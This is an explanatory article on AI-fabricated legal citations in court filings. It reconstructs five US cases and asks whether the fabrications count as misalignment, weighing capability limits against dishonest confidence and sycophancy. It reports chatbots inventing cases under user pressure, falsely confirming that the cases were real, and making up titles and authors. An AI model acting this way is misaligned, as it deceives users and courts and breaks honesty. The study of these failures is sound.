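# What court filings with fabricated citations reveal about misalignment in professional use

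## What is a fabricated citation, and when would it count as misalignment?

A fabricated citation refers to a court decision or other legal authority that does not exist, or combines the name of one case with the reference for another. Such citations have appeared in court filings in large numbers since 2023, when people began drafting legal documents with chatbots. Chatbots run on large language models, AI systems that write text by predicting it piece by piece. Courts have recorded well over two thousand cases in which someone relied on authorities that an AI system invented or misreported. Most of these people were lawyers or pro se litigants (people who go to court without a lawyer), but some were expert witnesses or even judges.

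False content that a language model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. The term describes the output without specifying the cause. Misalignment is a narrower term. It means that a model fails to do what its user or developer wants, although it can do so and can tell what they want. A model that invents a case because it has nothing better to offer and cannot notice the error lacks knowledge. A model that has grounds to doubt the case but still presents it as settled law has a different problem, which more legal data may not fix.

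### The parts of a citation

In the United States and other common-law countries, the decisions of higher courts bind lower ones. A lawyer who wants a judge to rule a certain way therefore has to cite earlier decisions that support that ruling. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) equate fabricating a citation with pointing to made-up law in order to win. Judges place a good deal of trust in filers, and if a filer has not checked the citations, the opposing lawyers, the law clerks and the judge have to do it. False citations existed before chatbots (Liu and colleagues point to a 2009 court document that discusses one), but they used to be rare.

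A full American citation looks like this: *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993). The case name comes first. Most names are two parties separated by "v.", while "In re" marks a proceeding without the usual opposing parties. "F.2d" is the reporter, the publication that prints the decision. Here it is the second series of the *Federal Reporter*, which covers the federal courts of appeals. The number before it, 995, is the volume, and the number after it, 348, should be the page where the decision begins. The pincite, 352–53, gives the pages relevant to the point being made. The parentheses contain the court, here the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, and the year.

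Every part of that line is in order, and the line is false. It comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT models draft legal documents. The reference 995 F.2d 348 leads to a different case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

A reader is unlikely to spot a fabricated citation without looking the case up. Bank account numbers often contain check digits, so a mistyped number fails at once. Legal citations have only a few weak checks, such as whether the volume fits the year and whether the reporter prints that court's decisions. A model that has processed many real citations will usually produce fabricated ones that pass both.

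A case's name is also an unreliable guide to whether the case is real. The best-known invention, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co.*, which a lawyer cited in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, has nearly the same name as a real one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) identifies the real case as *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*, an unrelated decision from 2008. When the judge attached the fake opinion to the 2023 sanctions order, Westlaw and Lexis, the two main subscription databases of American law, both added its full text. They also linked the citations inside it, which led to other fake cases. The publishers removed the text within days, but until then a careful lawyer who checked either database could have taken the case for real.

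### Five kinds of error

Liu and colleagues sorted the errors they found in court filings into five types. In the table, the examples of a wrong page and a false quotation are alterations they made to real briefs to test checking software. The other three examples come from filings.

| Error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | No decision matches the citation | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", cited by a pro se plaintiff in Nevada |
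| Mismatched name | Name and reference belong to two different cases | *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.*, 2019 WL 1396975; that Westlaw number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* |
| Wrong page | The case is right, but the passage is not on the page given | "830 F.3d at 511" where the passage is at 514 |
| False quotation | The quoted words are not in the decision | "resides within those exclusions" where the court wrote "falls within those carve-outs" |
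| Misrepresented content | The decision does not support the claim | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a rule on pleading defamation that the decision does not contain |

A citation is fabricated if the case does not exist or its name is mismatched. An authority is misrepresented if the source is real but does not contain the quotation or content the filer attributes to it. A single citation can have both problems, such as a wrong name and a false quotation.

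Some of these errors are better evidence of AI use than others. A wrong page number is very weak evidence, because people mistype numbers. The software that Liu and colleagues tested found more than ten human errors in briefs from before 2022. Lawyers can also overstate what a real case held without using AI. A nonexistent case with a plausible name and citation is stronger evidence that someone used a language model, because ordinary carelessness is less likely to produce one.

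UNC Law Library notes that there is still no agreed taxonomy of citation errors. Lexis, for example, plans labels for four kinds (a fictional citation, a fictional name on a real but unrelated citation, a fictional quotation and a fictional holding) but none for a wrong page. Counts of "hallucinated citations" from different sources may therefore include different kinds of error.

### How a language model writes a citation

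A language model without a database writes by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next fragment of text, based on the text so far, then picking one and adding it. It does not look anything up. After a case name and the number 995, "F.2d" is a very likely continuation, and a number of up to four digits is almost certain to follow that, but which number is still undetermined.

For a famous decision, the same name and numbers appear together many times in the training text, so the most likely continuation is also the correct one. An obscure decision may have appeared only a handful of times. The model has then learned the form of a citation far better than the details of that particular one, but it still generates a volume and page number. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give much the same explanation in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, where they say the model produces "citation-shaped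 completions" because training rewarded them.

A remembered citation and an invented one look identical on the page but may differ inside the model. The model may put nearly all the probability on a single number when it reproduces a citation that appeared many times in its training data, but spread the probability over hundreds of numbers when it makes one up. Experiments are needed to determine whether such differences are reliable enough to count as grounds for doubt.

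A retrieval tool first searches a database, then gives the documents it finds to a language model, which writes an answer from them. The model can copy the name, volume and page from a real document, so it has much less need to invent them. But the search can bring up the wrong documents, and the model can misread the right ones or fill a gap from memory. In a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, legal research tools of this type still erred in 17% to 33% of answers.

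### A test of misalignment

The definition of misalignment given above goes back to an appendix in a paper about computer code. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, a model from the AI company OpenAI that writes programs. They wanted to detect problems that would not go away, and might get worse, as models became more capable. The existing informal definition called a model aligned if it "intends" to do what the user wants, and it is unclear whether a language model intends anything. So they proposed conditions that an experimenter can check. A model is misaligned if it outputs B in a case where the user would prefer A, and if it is both

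- capable of outputting A instead, and
- capable of distinguishing situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

"Capable" includes abilities that do not show in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues accept two kinds of proof that a model has such an ability. The first is that a better prompt, or further training on a small amount of data, brings out the behaviour without adding a new ability. The second is that the model succeeds at a different task that requires the ability.

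They applied this test in their own experiment. They took 30 problems from a set of 158 programming problems and wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each. They then gave Codex new problems, preceded by three buggy solutions, three correct ones or none. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, so it was evidently able to do better. An explicit instruction to write correct code helped only a little, and the gap grew with the size of the model. They read the result as misalignment because a plain lack of skill ought to shrink as models grow. Their argument also depends on the assumption, which they did not demonstrate, that Codex could easily learn to recognise the instruction to write correct code. They considered whether the buggy examples had made Codex perform worse merely because they were unusual input, but thought this unlikely to matter much because the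 public code on which Codex had trained is full of such bugs.

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for a decision that supports some point of law. A is a real decision that supports the point or, failing that, a plain "I found none", which researchers call abstention. B is an invented decision. The lawyer clearly prefers A, since judges can sanction people who file B. A current chatbot can presumably distinguish a request for real authority from a request for a made-up case, such as one for a classroom exercise. The remaining question is whether the model was capable of A.

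To avoid fabricating citations and still be useful, a model must be able to give a case when it has one and abstain when it does not. A model that always answered "I found none" would never fabricate anything, but it would be useless. Abstaining selectively requires some difference inside the model between a remembered case and an invented one. A model already had this ability if a changed prompt or a little extra training makes it abstain in the right places, or if, when asked separately whether given cases exist, it can tell real from fake with good accuracy and without a search engine.

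A commenter on *Call for research on evaluating alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum for AI safety research, objects that the definition does not work in every case, whether A and B stand for exact outputs or for kinds of output. With citations, if A means one particular decision, a lawyer who has never heard of it cannot be said to want it. If A means real decisions in general, nearly every model is capable of A, since nearly every model can cite *Brown v. Board of Education*, and every invented citation would count as misalignment. A more sensible reading is that A means a truthful answer to the lawyer's question, and that the model must be shown to be capable of answering questions of that difficulty truthfully.

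The case is clearer when the model has a retrieval tool. If a search returns nothing and the model invents a court decision anyway, the text in its context already gave it grounds to say it found none. Current models can recognize a failed search, so the invention meets the test, and we don't need to examine the model's internal state to tell.

### The standard that developers set

Developers train today's chatbots to follow instructions as well as continue text, and they publish how they expect the chatbots to behave. This makes it much harder to argue that a chatbot works as intended when it continues a brief with something that looks like a citation. That argument had some merit for Codex, which was built to continue text.

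Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which treats honesty as close to an absolute rule. Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge where relevant, and not convey more confidence than it has. OpenAI reorganised its counterpart, the Model Spec, around five values on 29 October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of these, honesty and transparency, as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the versions and found the new one close to its predecessor in philosophy and practice (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

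A legal brief is a form of advocacy, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI forbids. Anthropic distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know are not the speaker's own view. A persuasive essay written on request is performative, so it is not a lie. The version of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier likewise had the model argue one side when a user asked. But permission to argue one side hardly covers fabricated citations, because the lawyer who asks for a one-sided brief still assumes that the cases it cites exist, and so will the judge.

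OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. A user's mood or hints should not change them, so a litigant's obvious need for a favourable precedent does not count as an instruction to make one up.

These are targets, and OpenAI says its models do not fully meet them. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations and had another model grade the answers. The grader rated 72% of GPT-4o's answers and 89% of GPT-5 Thinking's as compliant. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, since the prompts are simple and not weighted by importance. *SpecEval* (2025), which covers 16 models from six developers, reports gaps of up to 20% between the developers' published standards and their models' behaviour.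 Neither result is about legal citations in particular, but both are reasons not to assume that a model follows a rule because its developer has published it.

Anthropic's wording also brings back the earlier difficulty. A model that wrongly but wholeheartedly "believes" a case is real conveys no more confidence than it has, so it has made a mistake without breaking the rule against overstatement. But a lawyer who cannot tell whether a half-remembered case is real still knows that memory is poor at page numbers, and says so. A model could give the same general warning even with no signal about the individual case, and Anthropic's demand for uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning arguably requires it to.

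### Three explanations and their predictions

Shi and colleagues use a medical example to show how hard it is to tell what caused an output from the output alone. A model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it, and the same sentence could have any of three causes. The model may lack accurate information. It may have the contrary evidence but agree with the user anyway, because people who rated its answers during training preferred agreement. Or it may have some goal that the user's false belief would serve. For invented court cases, three explanations should be considered separately.

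The first explanation is a capability limit: the model lacked the knowledge or tools to give a true answer and could not tell that its answer was false. If so, errors should fall as models learn more law and gain access to databases. Follow-up questions and inspection of the model's internal state should also fail to distinguish the cases it invented from the real ones it cites. The second prediction is a better test. Developers work on honesty while they add knowledge, so a falling error rate would fit the other explanations nearly as well.

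Dishonest confidence means that the model stated as certain something it had internal grounds to doubt. If this explanation is right, the model can tell invented cases from real ones but does not say so. An experimenter could test this by asking the model again in a fresh conversation, measuring its internal activity, or rewarding it for abstaining. "Dishonest" need not imply a plan. Shi and colleagues call a system "strategic" only if there is evidence that it has an objective, represents the user's false belief as a means to that objective, and chooses its output for that reason. They place fabricated citations at the other end of the scale, as a side effect of training. A model rewarded in training for sounding sure could show dishonest confidence without aiming to deceive anyone.

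The remaining candidate is sycophancy, which means bending an answer towards what the user believes or wants at the expense of truth. It is the easiest candidate to test from outside, because it predicts that errors will change with the user's stated aim even when the legal question stays the same. One could ask whether a landlord may keep a deposit, once as a neutral student and once as a tenant who must win on Friday, and count the false cases in each set of answers. A difference in which real cases the model cites would not be evidence of sycophancy, since a tenant properly wants cases that favour tenants. But if the model abstains for the student and invents cases for the tenant, that is good evidence that it was capable of A. The main alternative explanation would be that the longer or more emotional wording caused the errors, and a control prompt of similar length and tone, with no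 side to take, could check for that.

The three can also work together. A model may have no relevant decision to cite, carry a faint signal that the case name it is about to write is unfamiliar, and write it anyway because the user has already rejected two answers of "none found". A database, training that rewarded abstention, or a user who had not pressed might each have prevented the fabrication. So a remedy can work even if the cause it removed was not the only one.

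## What do the court records show about the exchange between user and chatbot?

Telling these explanations apart would ideally involve reading the whole conversation, including any follow-up questions, and knowing what the user looked up afterwards. Courts rarely see all of this because they rarely need to. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court paper certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it, so a judge can punish a lawyer for citing a nonexistent case without knowing what the lawyer typed into a chatbot. Most of the evidence about what users typed comes from their own explanations after someone caught the error.

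Five American cases contain enough detail to reconstruct at least part of an exchange. What users asked the chatbot to do ranged from finding precedents to formatting a single reference.

### Mata v. Avianca: a search for supporting cases

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers two years to sue, and in January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late. Mata's lawyers wanted to reply that a bankruptcy had "tolled", or paused, the deadline. Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes how they prepared that reply and gives the most detailed account of an exchange in any of the five cases.

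Steven Schwartz did the research. His firm worked mainly in New York's state courts and had no Westlaw or LexisNexis account. Its Fastcase subscription gave limited access to federal decisions. When Schwartz couldn't find what he needed on Fastcase, he turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before. He told the court he had assumed it was "like a super search engine".

Castel quoted five of the lawyer's prompts. The first told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" under the Convention. ChatGPT replied with general descriptions of the Convention, limitation periods and the federal bankruptcy stay, which halts lawsuits against a bankrupt party. It said the answer depended on the law of the country where the plaintiff sues, but then stated that a bankruptcy filing does toll, or pause, the deadline. It cited no cases. The caveat about national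 law was doubtful because, as Castel noted, courts have generally held that the Convention aims at a uniform time limit across countries.

Schwartz then asked for supporting cases. His next three prompts, in the order Castel listed them, began "provide case law in support", "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases". In the last of the five, he asked for decisions that had permitted tolling under the Convention. In Castel's words, "the chatbot complied by making them up", producing summaries and excerpts of decisions that do not exist. Castel did not mention any warning attached to them.

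The chatbot probably should have declined to cite any cases. Avianca's lawyers told the court that Mata had cited no existing authority for the tolling argument, and Schwartz never produced any. Castel also found that most of the real authorities in the filing did not support the points they were cited for. Only one did so fully, and one other did so in part.

The chatbot started inventing cases when Schwartz began to demand them. This is consistent with both sycophancy and a capability limit, because a model that cannot tell remembered cases from invented ones would also start inventing them when asked for citations. The quoted prompts do not include a neutral version of the request, which could distinguish between the two explanations.

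Schwartz confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases on Fastcase but could not find the full text of *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. His testimony does not establish whether he searched for it before the first filing, on 1 March, or only before a later one in April. Castel thought the timing made little difference, since either way Schwartz knew of the failed search before he submitted something to the court. Schwartz said he had assumed the case was unpublished or hard to get. "I just never thought it could be made up," he said. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the March paper because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca read it for style but did not look up any of the cases.

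Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not locate most of the cases, and listed seven by name. Castel also searched without success, and in April he ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. LoDuca filed what purported to be copies or excerpts of eight, six of which ChatGPT had made up. The ninth, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, was also invented. LoDuca reported that he could not find it and explained only that the court had cited it in *Varghese*, another invented decision.

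The invented opinions look convincing only at a glance. *Varghese* lists a panel of three real appeal judges, names one of them as its author, and has a docket number that belongs to a different case. It starts as a claim for the death of George Scaria Varghese and turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese about an airline that kept him off an overbooked flight from Bangkok. The plaintiff's bankruptcy changes from one chapter of the Bankruptcy Code to another without explanation, and the text breaks off before it reaches a conclusion. Some of the decisions it cites do not exist, and others are real but concern different subjects. Castel called the opinion's legal analysis "gibberish". Another of the six invented opinions, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent.

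So ChatGPT produced several pages that looked like a judgment but did not make sense as one. This fits the earlier explanation that a model can learn the form of a citation much better than the facts behind it. A lawyer who had read *Varghese* carefully would have had good reason to doubt it. Castel's findings do not include the prompts that produced these longer texts, so part of the exchange is still missing.

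At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and "Are the other cases you provided fake". ChatGPT answered that the cases were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis and in the *Federal Reporter*. Schwartz gave the court undated screenshots of these answers and two conflicting accounts of when he had asked. In an affidavit of 25 May he presented the answers as the reason he had trusted the cases, which implied that he had asked before filing. In a declaration of 6 June he said he had asked only after the court's order of 4 May, which required LoDuca to explain why the court should not punish him. By then Schwartz already strongly suspected that *Varghese* was fake, according to the declaration. Castel treated the shifting accounts as evidence of bad faith.

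The date matters a great deal for judging Schwartz. If the June version is right, the assurances misled nobody, because the cases were already before the court. The date matters less for judging ChatGPT, which repeated a falsehood when asked about it directly. The screenshots are weak evidence about whether the model had any grounds for doubt, because a model that answers "yes" to every such question would have produced the same ones. The record also doesn't show Schwartz asking the same questions about real cases, so there is nothing to compare the answers with.

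On 22 June 2023 Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He remarked that the record would look "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the problem in March or April. An early admission would probably also have made the record less useful as evidence about ChatGPT. Schwartz attached the history of his prompts and ChatGPT's responses to a declaration defending himself against sanctions, and he would have had less reason to do so if he had confessed at once.

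### Wadsworth v. Walmart: case law for a motion already written

A family in Wyoming sued Walmart and the manufacturer Jetson over a hoverboard they said was defective. In January 2025 their lawyers filed motions in limine, which ask a judge to keep certain evidence from the jury. Eight of the nine cases cited in the motions did not exist.

Rudwin Ayala of Morgan & Morgan drafted the motions, then uploaded the text to MX2.law, the firm's own AI platform, to add case law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025) reproduces his requests. He asked the tool to "add to this Motion in Limine Federal Case law from Wyoming" on the requirements for such motions, and then to "add more case law regarding motions in limine". He also asked for a new paragraph, supported by Wyoming federal cases, arguing that the judge should exclude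 any suggestion that a discarded cigarette had started the fire. He then made further requests for case law.

Not all of these prompts are partisan. A lawyer on either side could have asked for the requirements for a motion in limine, a routine matter on which there must be plenty of real decisions. If MX2.law invented cases in response to such requests, the reason was probably neither what the user wanted nor a lack of real cases. But the court did not reproduce the tool's replies or identify which prompts led to the eight invented cases, so all eight could have come from the paragraph about the cigarette and the requests after it.

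The court described the tool, MX2.law, as an in-house "database", but it also did not say which language model the tool used or whether it searched any collection of decisions before answering. So the record does not show whether the tool invented cases after an empty search, which would be clear misalignment, or had no search function.

Nobody seems to have asked MX2.law whether the cases were real. The opposing lawyers got ChatGPT to identify one of them and sent the court a screenshot. They concluded that the cases "can be found on ChatGPT". The court cautioned that ChatGPT uses everything typed earlier in a conversation, so the lawyers' own input may have supplied the case, and that the screenshot might not show the whole conversation. A chatbot's ability to identify a case is therefore poor evidence either that the case exists or that the chatbot invented it.

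Ayala told the court that he had never used AI in this way before and had added the cases without verifying them. His other filings contained real cases with Westlaw numbers, so he apparently had access to a legal database. A close reader could also have spotted problems in the fabricated citations, which had no pincites and, where they gave a Westlaw or Lexis number, lacked the required full date. According to Legal AI Governance's *Wadsworth v. Walmart Inc*, an entry in an online tracker, the court fined Ayala $3,000 and revoked his temporary permission to appear in Wyoming. Two other lawyers whose signatures were on the motions paid $1,000 each.

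### Kohls v. Ellison: a placeholder in a list of notes

In the remaining cases, it is less clear that the user asked for sources at all. A Minnesota law restricts spreading deepfakes (realistic AI-generated videos of people) to harm a candidate or sway an election. Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson challenged the law in federal court. In its defense, Attorney General Keith Ellison filed a sworn declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford communication professor, on 1 November 2024. The declaration cited two academic articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

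Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* identifies one of the fabricated articles as "The Influence of Deepfake Videos on Political Attitudes and Behavior". The cited journal is real, but the pages given belong to unrelated articles, according to a motion by Kohls and Franson quoted by Law & Crime. The pattern is familiar from invented court decisions, where a real volume and page lead to a different case.

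Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* reprints long passages from a second declaration in which Hancock explained himself. He had listed his main points in Microsoft Word, then pasted some of the lists into GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with an instruction such as "draft a short paragraph based on the following points". Two of the lists ended with "[cite]", his reminder to add a reference later. GPT-4o wrote the paragraphs and replaced each reminder with an invented reference. Hancock pasted the result back into Word and edited the substance, but with the reminders gone, he forgot about the references.

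Hancock gave the wording of these prompts from memory and wrote that he could not remember exactly what he had typed. In *Plaintiffs' Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison's Motion*, the challengers' lawyers, Bednarz, Seaton and colleagues (2024), replied that he did not need to rely on memory because ChatGPT keeps logs of past sessions. They asked Ellison's office to have the logs preserved, but learned only that it had passed the request to Hancock's lawyer. Judge Laura Provinzino relied on Hancock's account in her decision and did not quote any log.

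If the account is right, GPT-4o may have misjudged what Hancock wanted. "[cite]" at the end of a list can mean "put a citation here" or "leave this for me", and he meant the second. The test from the previous section requires that the model be able to tell what the user wants, and here GPT-4o may well have been unable to. But neither reading calls for an article that does not exist. GPT-4o could have satisfied both by leaving the bracket alone, and a model that can write the paragraph can easily do that.

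Real references existed, including an article that Hancock had co-written and had already cited two paragraphs earlier in the declaration. It is unknown whether that earlier paragraph was in GPT-4o's input, because Hancock described pasting only the lists. Bednarz and colleagues also doubted that the article supports his claim that people are more likely to believe deepfake videos than false text. They quoted a passage reporting that people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video, and noted that the article only speculates that deepfakes could have a greater impact. On their reading, Hancock misrepresented the article when he substituted it for the fabricated citation.

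Hancock normally checks the references in his academic papers with special software, but he skipped this step for the court. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude*, issued in January 2025, Provinzino called his explanation plausible and accepted that the errors were unintentional, but she refused to consider his testimony.

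### Noland v. Land of the Free: a brief to improve

Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent, sued the owners of two Los Angeles properties over unpaid wages and commissions. A judge ruled against her without a trial, and her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, appealed. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land* (2025), 21 of the 23 quotations from court decisions in his opening brief were fabricated. Most of the decisions exist, unlike the invented cases in *Mata* and *Wadsworth*.

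One example concerns a rule that restricts repeated motions for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial). The owners filed a second motion after a judge rejected their first on procedural grounds. Mostafavi's brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* as holding that the restriction "applies even when the prior motion was denied on procedural grounds". The quotation would have helped Noland, but it was invented, and *Schimmel* does not mention summary judgment. The California Supreme Court had already settled the point the other way in 2005, holding in *Le Francois v. Goel* that the rule does not limit a trial court's power to reconsider its own rulings.

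What Mostafavi asked ChatGPT to do is less clear. At the oral hearing, he said he had written the first drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and run the results through other AI platforms to look for errors. In his written response, he had acknowledged using AI "to support citation of legal issues", which sounds more like a request for legal authority than for better prose. The opinion contains neither his prompts nor his original drafts, so a reader cannot tell which quotations ChatGPT added, which it altered, or whether the arguments they support were already in the draft.

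A request for better prose could still produce false quotations. When a chatbot improves a document, it generates the text again piece by piece, including the citations, and any of them can change. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hallucinated Citations Created When Using Generative AI* (2025) reprints a sworn account that suggests this can happen. In it, a lawyer in *Green Building Initiative v. Green Globe* describes finding authorities on Westlaw and then using Microsoft's Copilot to correct the grammar, spelling and clumsy sentences of a brief that turned out to contain hallucinated citations. However, both lawyers had an obvious reason to understate their use of AI, and nobody can check their accounts without the drafts.

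In *Noland*, unusually, the lawyer, Mostafavi, had AI systems review the text before he filed it. Mixon, a managing attorney at the same court, identifies them as Claude, Gemini and Grok in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, and writes that the platforms "amplified each other's fabrications". The opinion does not support a claim that specific, because it does not describe what the three returned. They may have missed the false quotations, added new ones, or raised doubts that Mostafavi never read. He admitted he had not read the AI-enhanced briefs before filing them. Daily Journal's *State Court of Appeal issues 1st opinion sanctioning lawyer for AI hallucinations* quotes him as saying, "I looked at the format, not the content". The court, which had found the fabrications itself, ordered him to pay $10,000.

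### Concord v. Anthropic: a reference to format

Concord and other music publishers are suing Anthropic over the use of song lyrics to train Claude. In 2025 the two sides disputed how many of Claude's conversations Anthropic had to hand over, and Olivia Chen, an Anthropic data scientist, filed a declaration on the proper sample size. At a hearing on 13 May the publishers' lawyer said that one of the articles cited in the declaration did not exist. Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?* reported that Anthropic's lawyers seemed surprised, and one suggested on the spot that the study might be real and only the authors' names wrong.

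In *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), Dukanovic, a lawyer, explained under oath how Claude got a citation wrong. A colleague had used Google to find a real article by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke on margins of error for rare events. Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors.

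The lawyers opened the link, read the article and concluded that it supported Chen's point. They corrected the volume and page numbers but did not notice that the title and authors were wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that the citation had the correct link, volume, page numbers and year, which is true of the citation as filed. But the volume and page numbers were right at least partly because the lawyers had corrected them, so Claude's own answer was probably worse than the filed version.

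Dukanovic also reported two smaller errors from the same formatting process. It changed the title "Computing Necessary Sample Size" to "Sample Size Estimation" and added the word "Lower" to "Windward Environmental LLC". A person retyping the references might make slips like these, but a person with the article open would be much less likely to invent a new title and new authors for it.

In Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), the publishers rejected the claim that this was an honest citation mistake and asked how Claude could have ignored the details of the linked article and produced something that does not exist. Most likely, Claude never opened the link. A web address may identify little beyond the journal, so a model working only from the address has to recall the title and authors from memory or make them up. Dukanovic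 did not say whether Claude could read web pages in that conversation. If it could not, the honest reply would have been to say so and ask for the title. Making up the details instead would be a fairly strong case of misalignment, because a model can generally tell whether its context contains the text of an article or only a link.

Dukanovic already had an article that she thought supported Chen, and she gained nothing from a different title or different authors. A wish to please her might explain why Claude produced a complete citation instead of admitting a gap, but it does not explain why Claude invented the title and authors. In *Mata*, a wish to please the user is hard to rule out as an explanation for what the chatbot invented.

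Dukanovic described the prompt and the answer but attached neither. She said the lawyers had kept all information related to Chen's declaration, as the court had directed, and that she understood Anthropic had kept its own records. A log may well survive. The magistrate judge later struck part of Chen's declaration and held that the error undermined the declaration's overall credibility, as the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported.

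### The four stages compared

Only *Mata* offers anything from all four stages of the exchange. In the table, italics mark what is missing or uncertain.

| Case | What the user asked | What the system produced | What it said when questioned | What the person checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | Argue for tolling, then supply cases; *prompts for the longer opinions missing* | Six invented decisions, in excerpts | The cases are real and in the main databases; *date disputed* | Confirmed two cases; searched for *Varghese* and failed |
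| *Wadsworth* | Add Wyoming federal case law to a motion | Eight nonexistent cases; *replies missing* | *No question recorded* | Nothing |
| *Kohls* | Turn notes containing "[cite]" into paragraphs; *wording from memory* | Two nonexistent articles, and wrong authors for a third; *log missing* | *No question recorded* | Edited the substance; skipped the usual reference software |
| *Noland* | "Enhance" draft briefs; *prompts and drafts missing* | 21 false quotations in the opening brief; *replies missing* | *Other chatbots reviewed the text; their answers missing* | Format only |
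| *Concord* | Format a citation from a link; *exact prompt missing* | Right journal, year and link, wrong title and authors; *reply missing* | *No question recorded* | Content, volume and pages; overlooked title and authors |

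## How are fabricated citations detected, and which ones get through?

The public knows about these exchanges only because somebody noticed an error in a filing. In *Mata* the airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and in *Noland* the appeal court discovered the false quotations itself. A false citation that nobody looks up never enters any list of AI failures, so which ones are recorded depends on who checks and what they look for. Liu and colleagues point out that people still do most of this checking by hand.

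### Who catches them

Opposing lawyers have the strongest motive to catch fabricated citations. To answer a brief, they normally read the cases it relies on, hoping to show that those cases don't apply, and showing that a case doesn't exist helps them even more. This happened in 2025 in *Grimmer v. Citibank*, a federal case in Minnesota. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, records that a pro se litigant cited numerous nonexistent cases and that the bank identified them in its reply. The litigant admitted relying on an AI drafting tool and apologised. The court confirmed that several of the cases did not exist but declined to pursue sanctions.

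Opposing lawyers also have a financial incentive to detect fabricated citations. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), they have realized they can ask to be paid for the time they spend contesting such filings. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations.

This check fails if the opponent doesn't verify the citations either. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the Mississippi city over legal fees. The June 2026 sanctions order from the Northern District of Mississippi lists six invented cases in three filings. Four were in two memoranda for the city. Withers's lawyers responded to one of those memoranda without noticing its invented case, and cited two other invented cases in their response. The judge's chambers could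 not locate the six cases, and all four lawyers learned of the problem from the court's show-cause order, which required them to explain why they should not be sanctioned. Two of them had used AI without verifying its output. The other two, who were local counsel, had signed the filings without reviewing them. The court halted the case and cancelled the trial.

Sometimes lawyers find errors in their own side's filings. A sanctions order from the Central District of California (2025) cites *United States v. Cohen*, a New York case in which a defence lawyer volunteered that she had been "unable to verify" citations in a colleague's brief. The New York court did not find bad faith. More often, lawyers check their filings after a judge has started asking questions. In *Withers*, one of the local lawyers had every citation in her side's filings checked after the show-cause order. The check found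 misrepresentations of law, a false quotation and a second appearance of one of the invented cases, none of which the court had listed, so a court that catches one fabrication may not have caught them all.

Software is the newest way to detect fabricated citations. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, PelAIkan, and points readers to sample reports in the database, though the database covers only cases that a court has already dealt with. Liu and colleagues' software found human errors in older briefs, including a wrong volume number in *Abbey v. United States*, where the lawyers had cited *Vela v. City of Houston* as 216 F.3d 659 instead of 276 F.3d 659. In neither example did software find an AI-fabricated citation in a live dispute before a person did.

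There appears to be no published count of how many fabricated citations are detected by each route. Charlotin's table has columns for the court, the party, the AI tool, the kind of error and the penalty, but none for who found the error. Bloomberg Government reported only that opposing lawyers "often" point out invented cases and that judges "sometimes" discover them. Even a full count of court decisions would understate how often lawyers catch their own errors, because a lawyer who spots a false case before filing deletes it.

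### Fabrications that reached a judge

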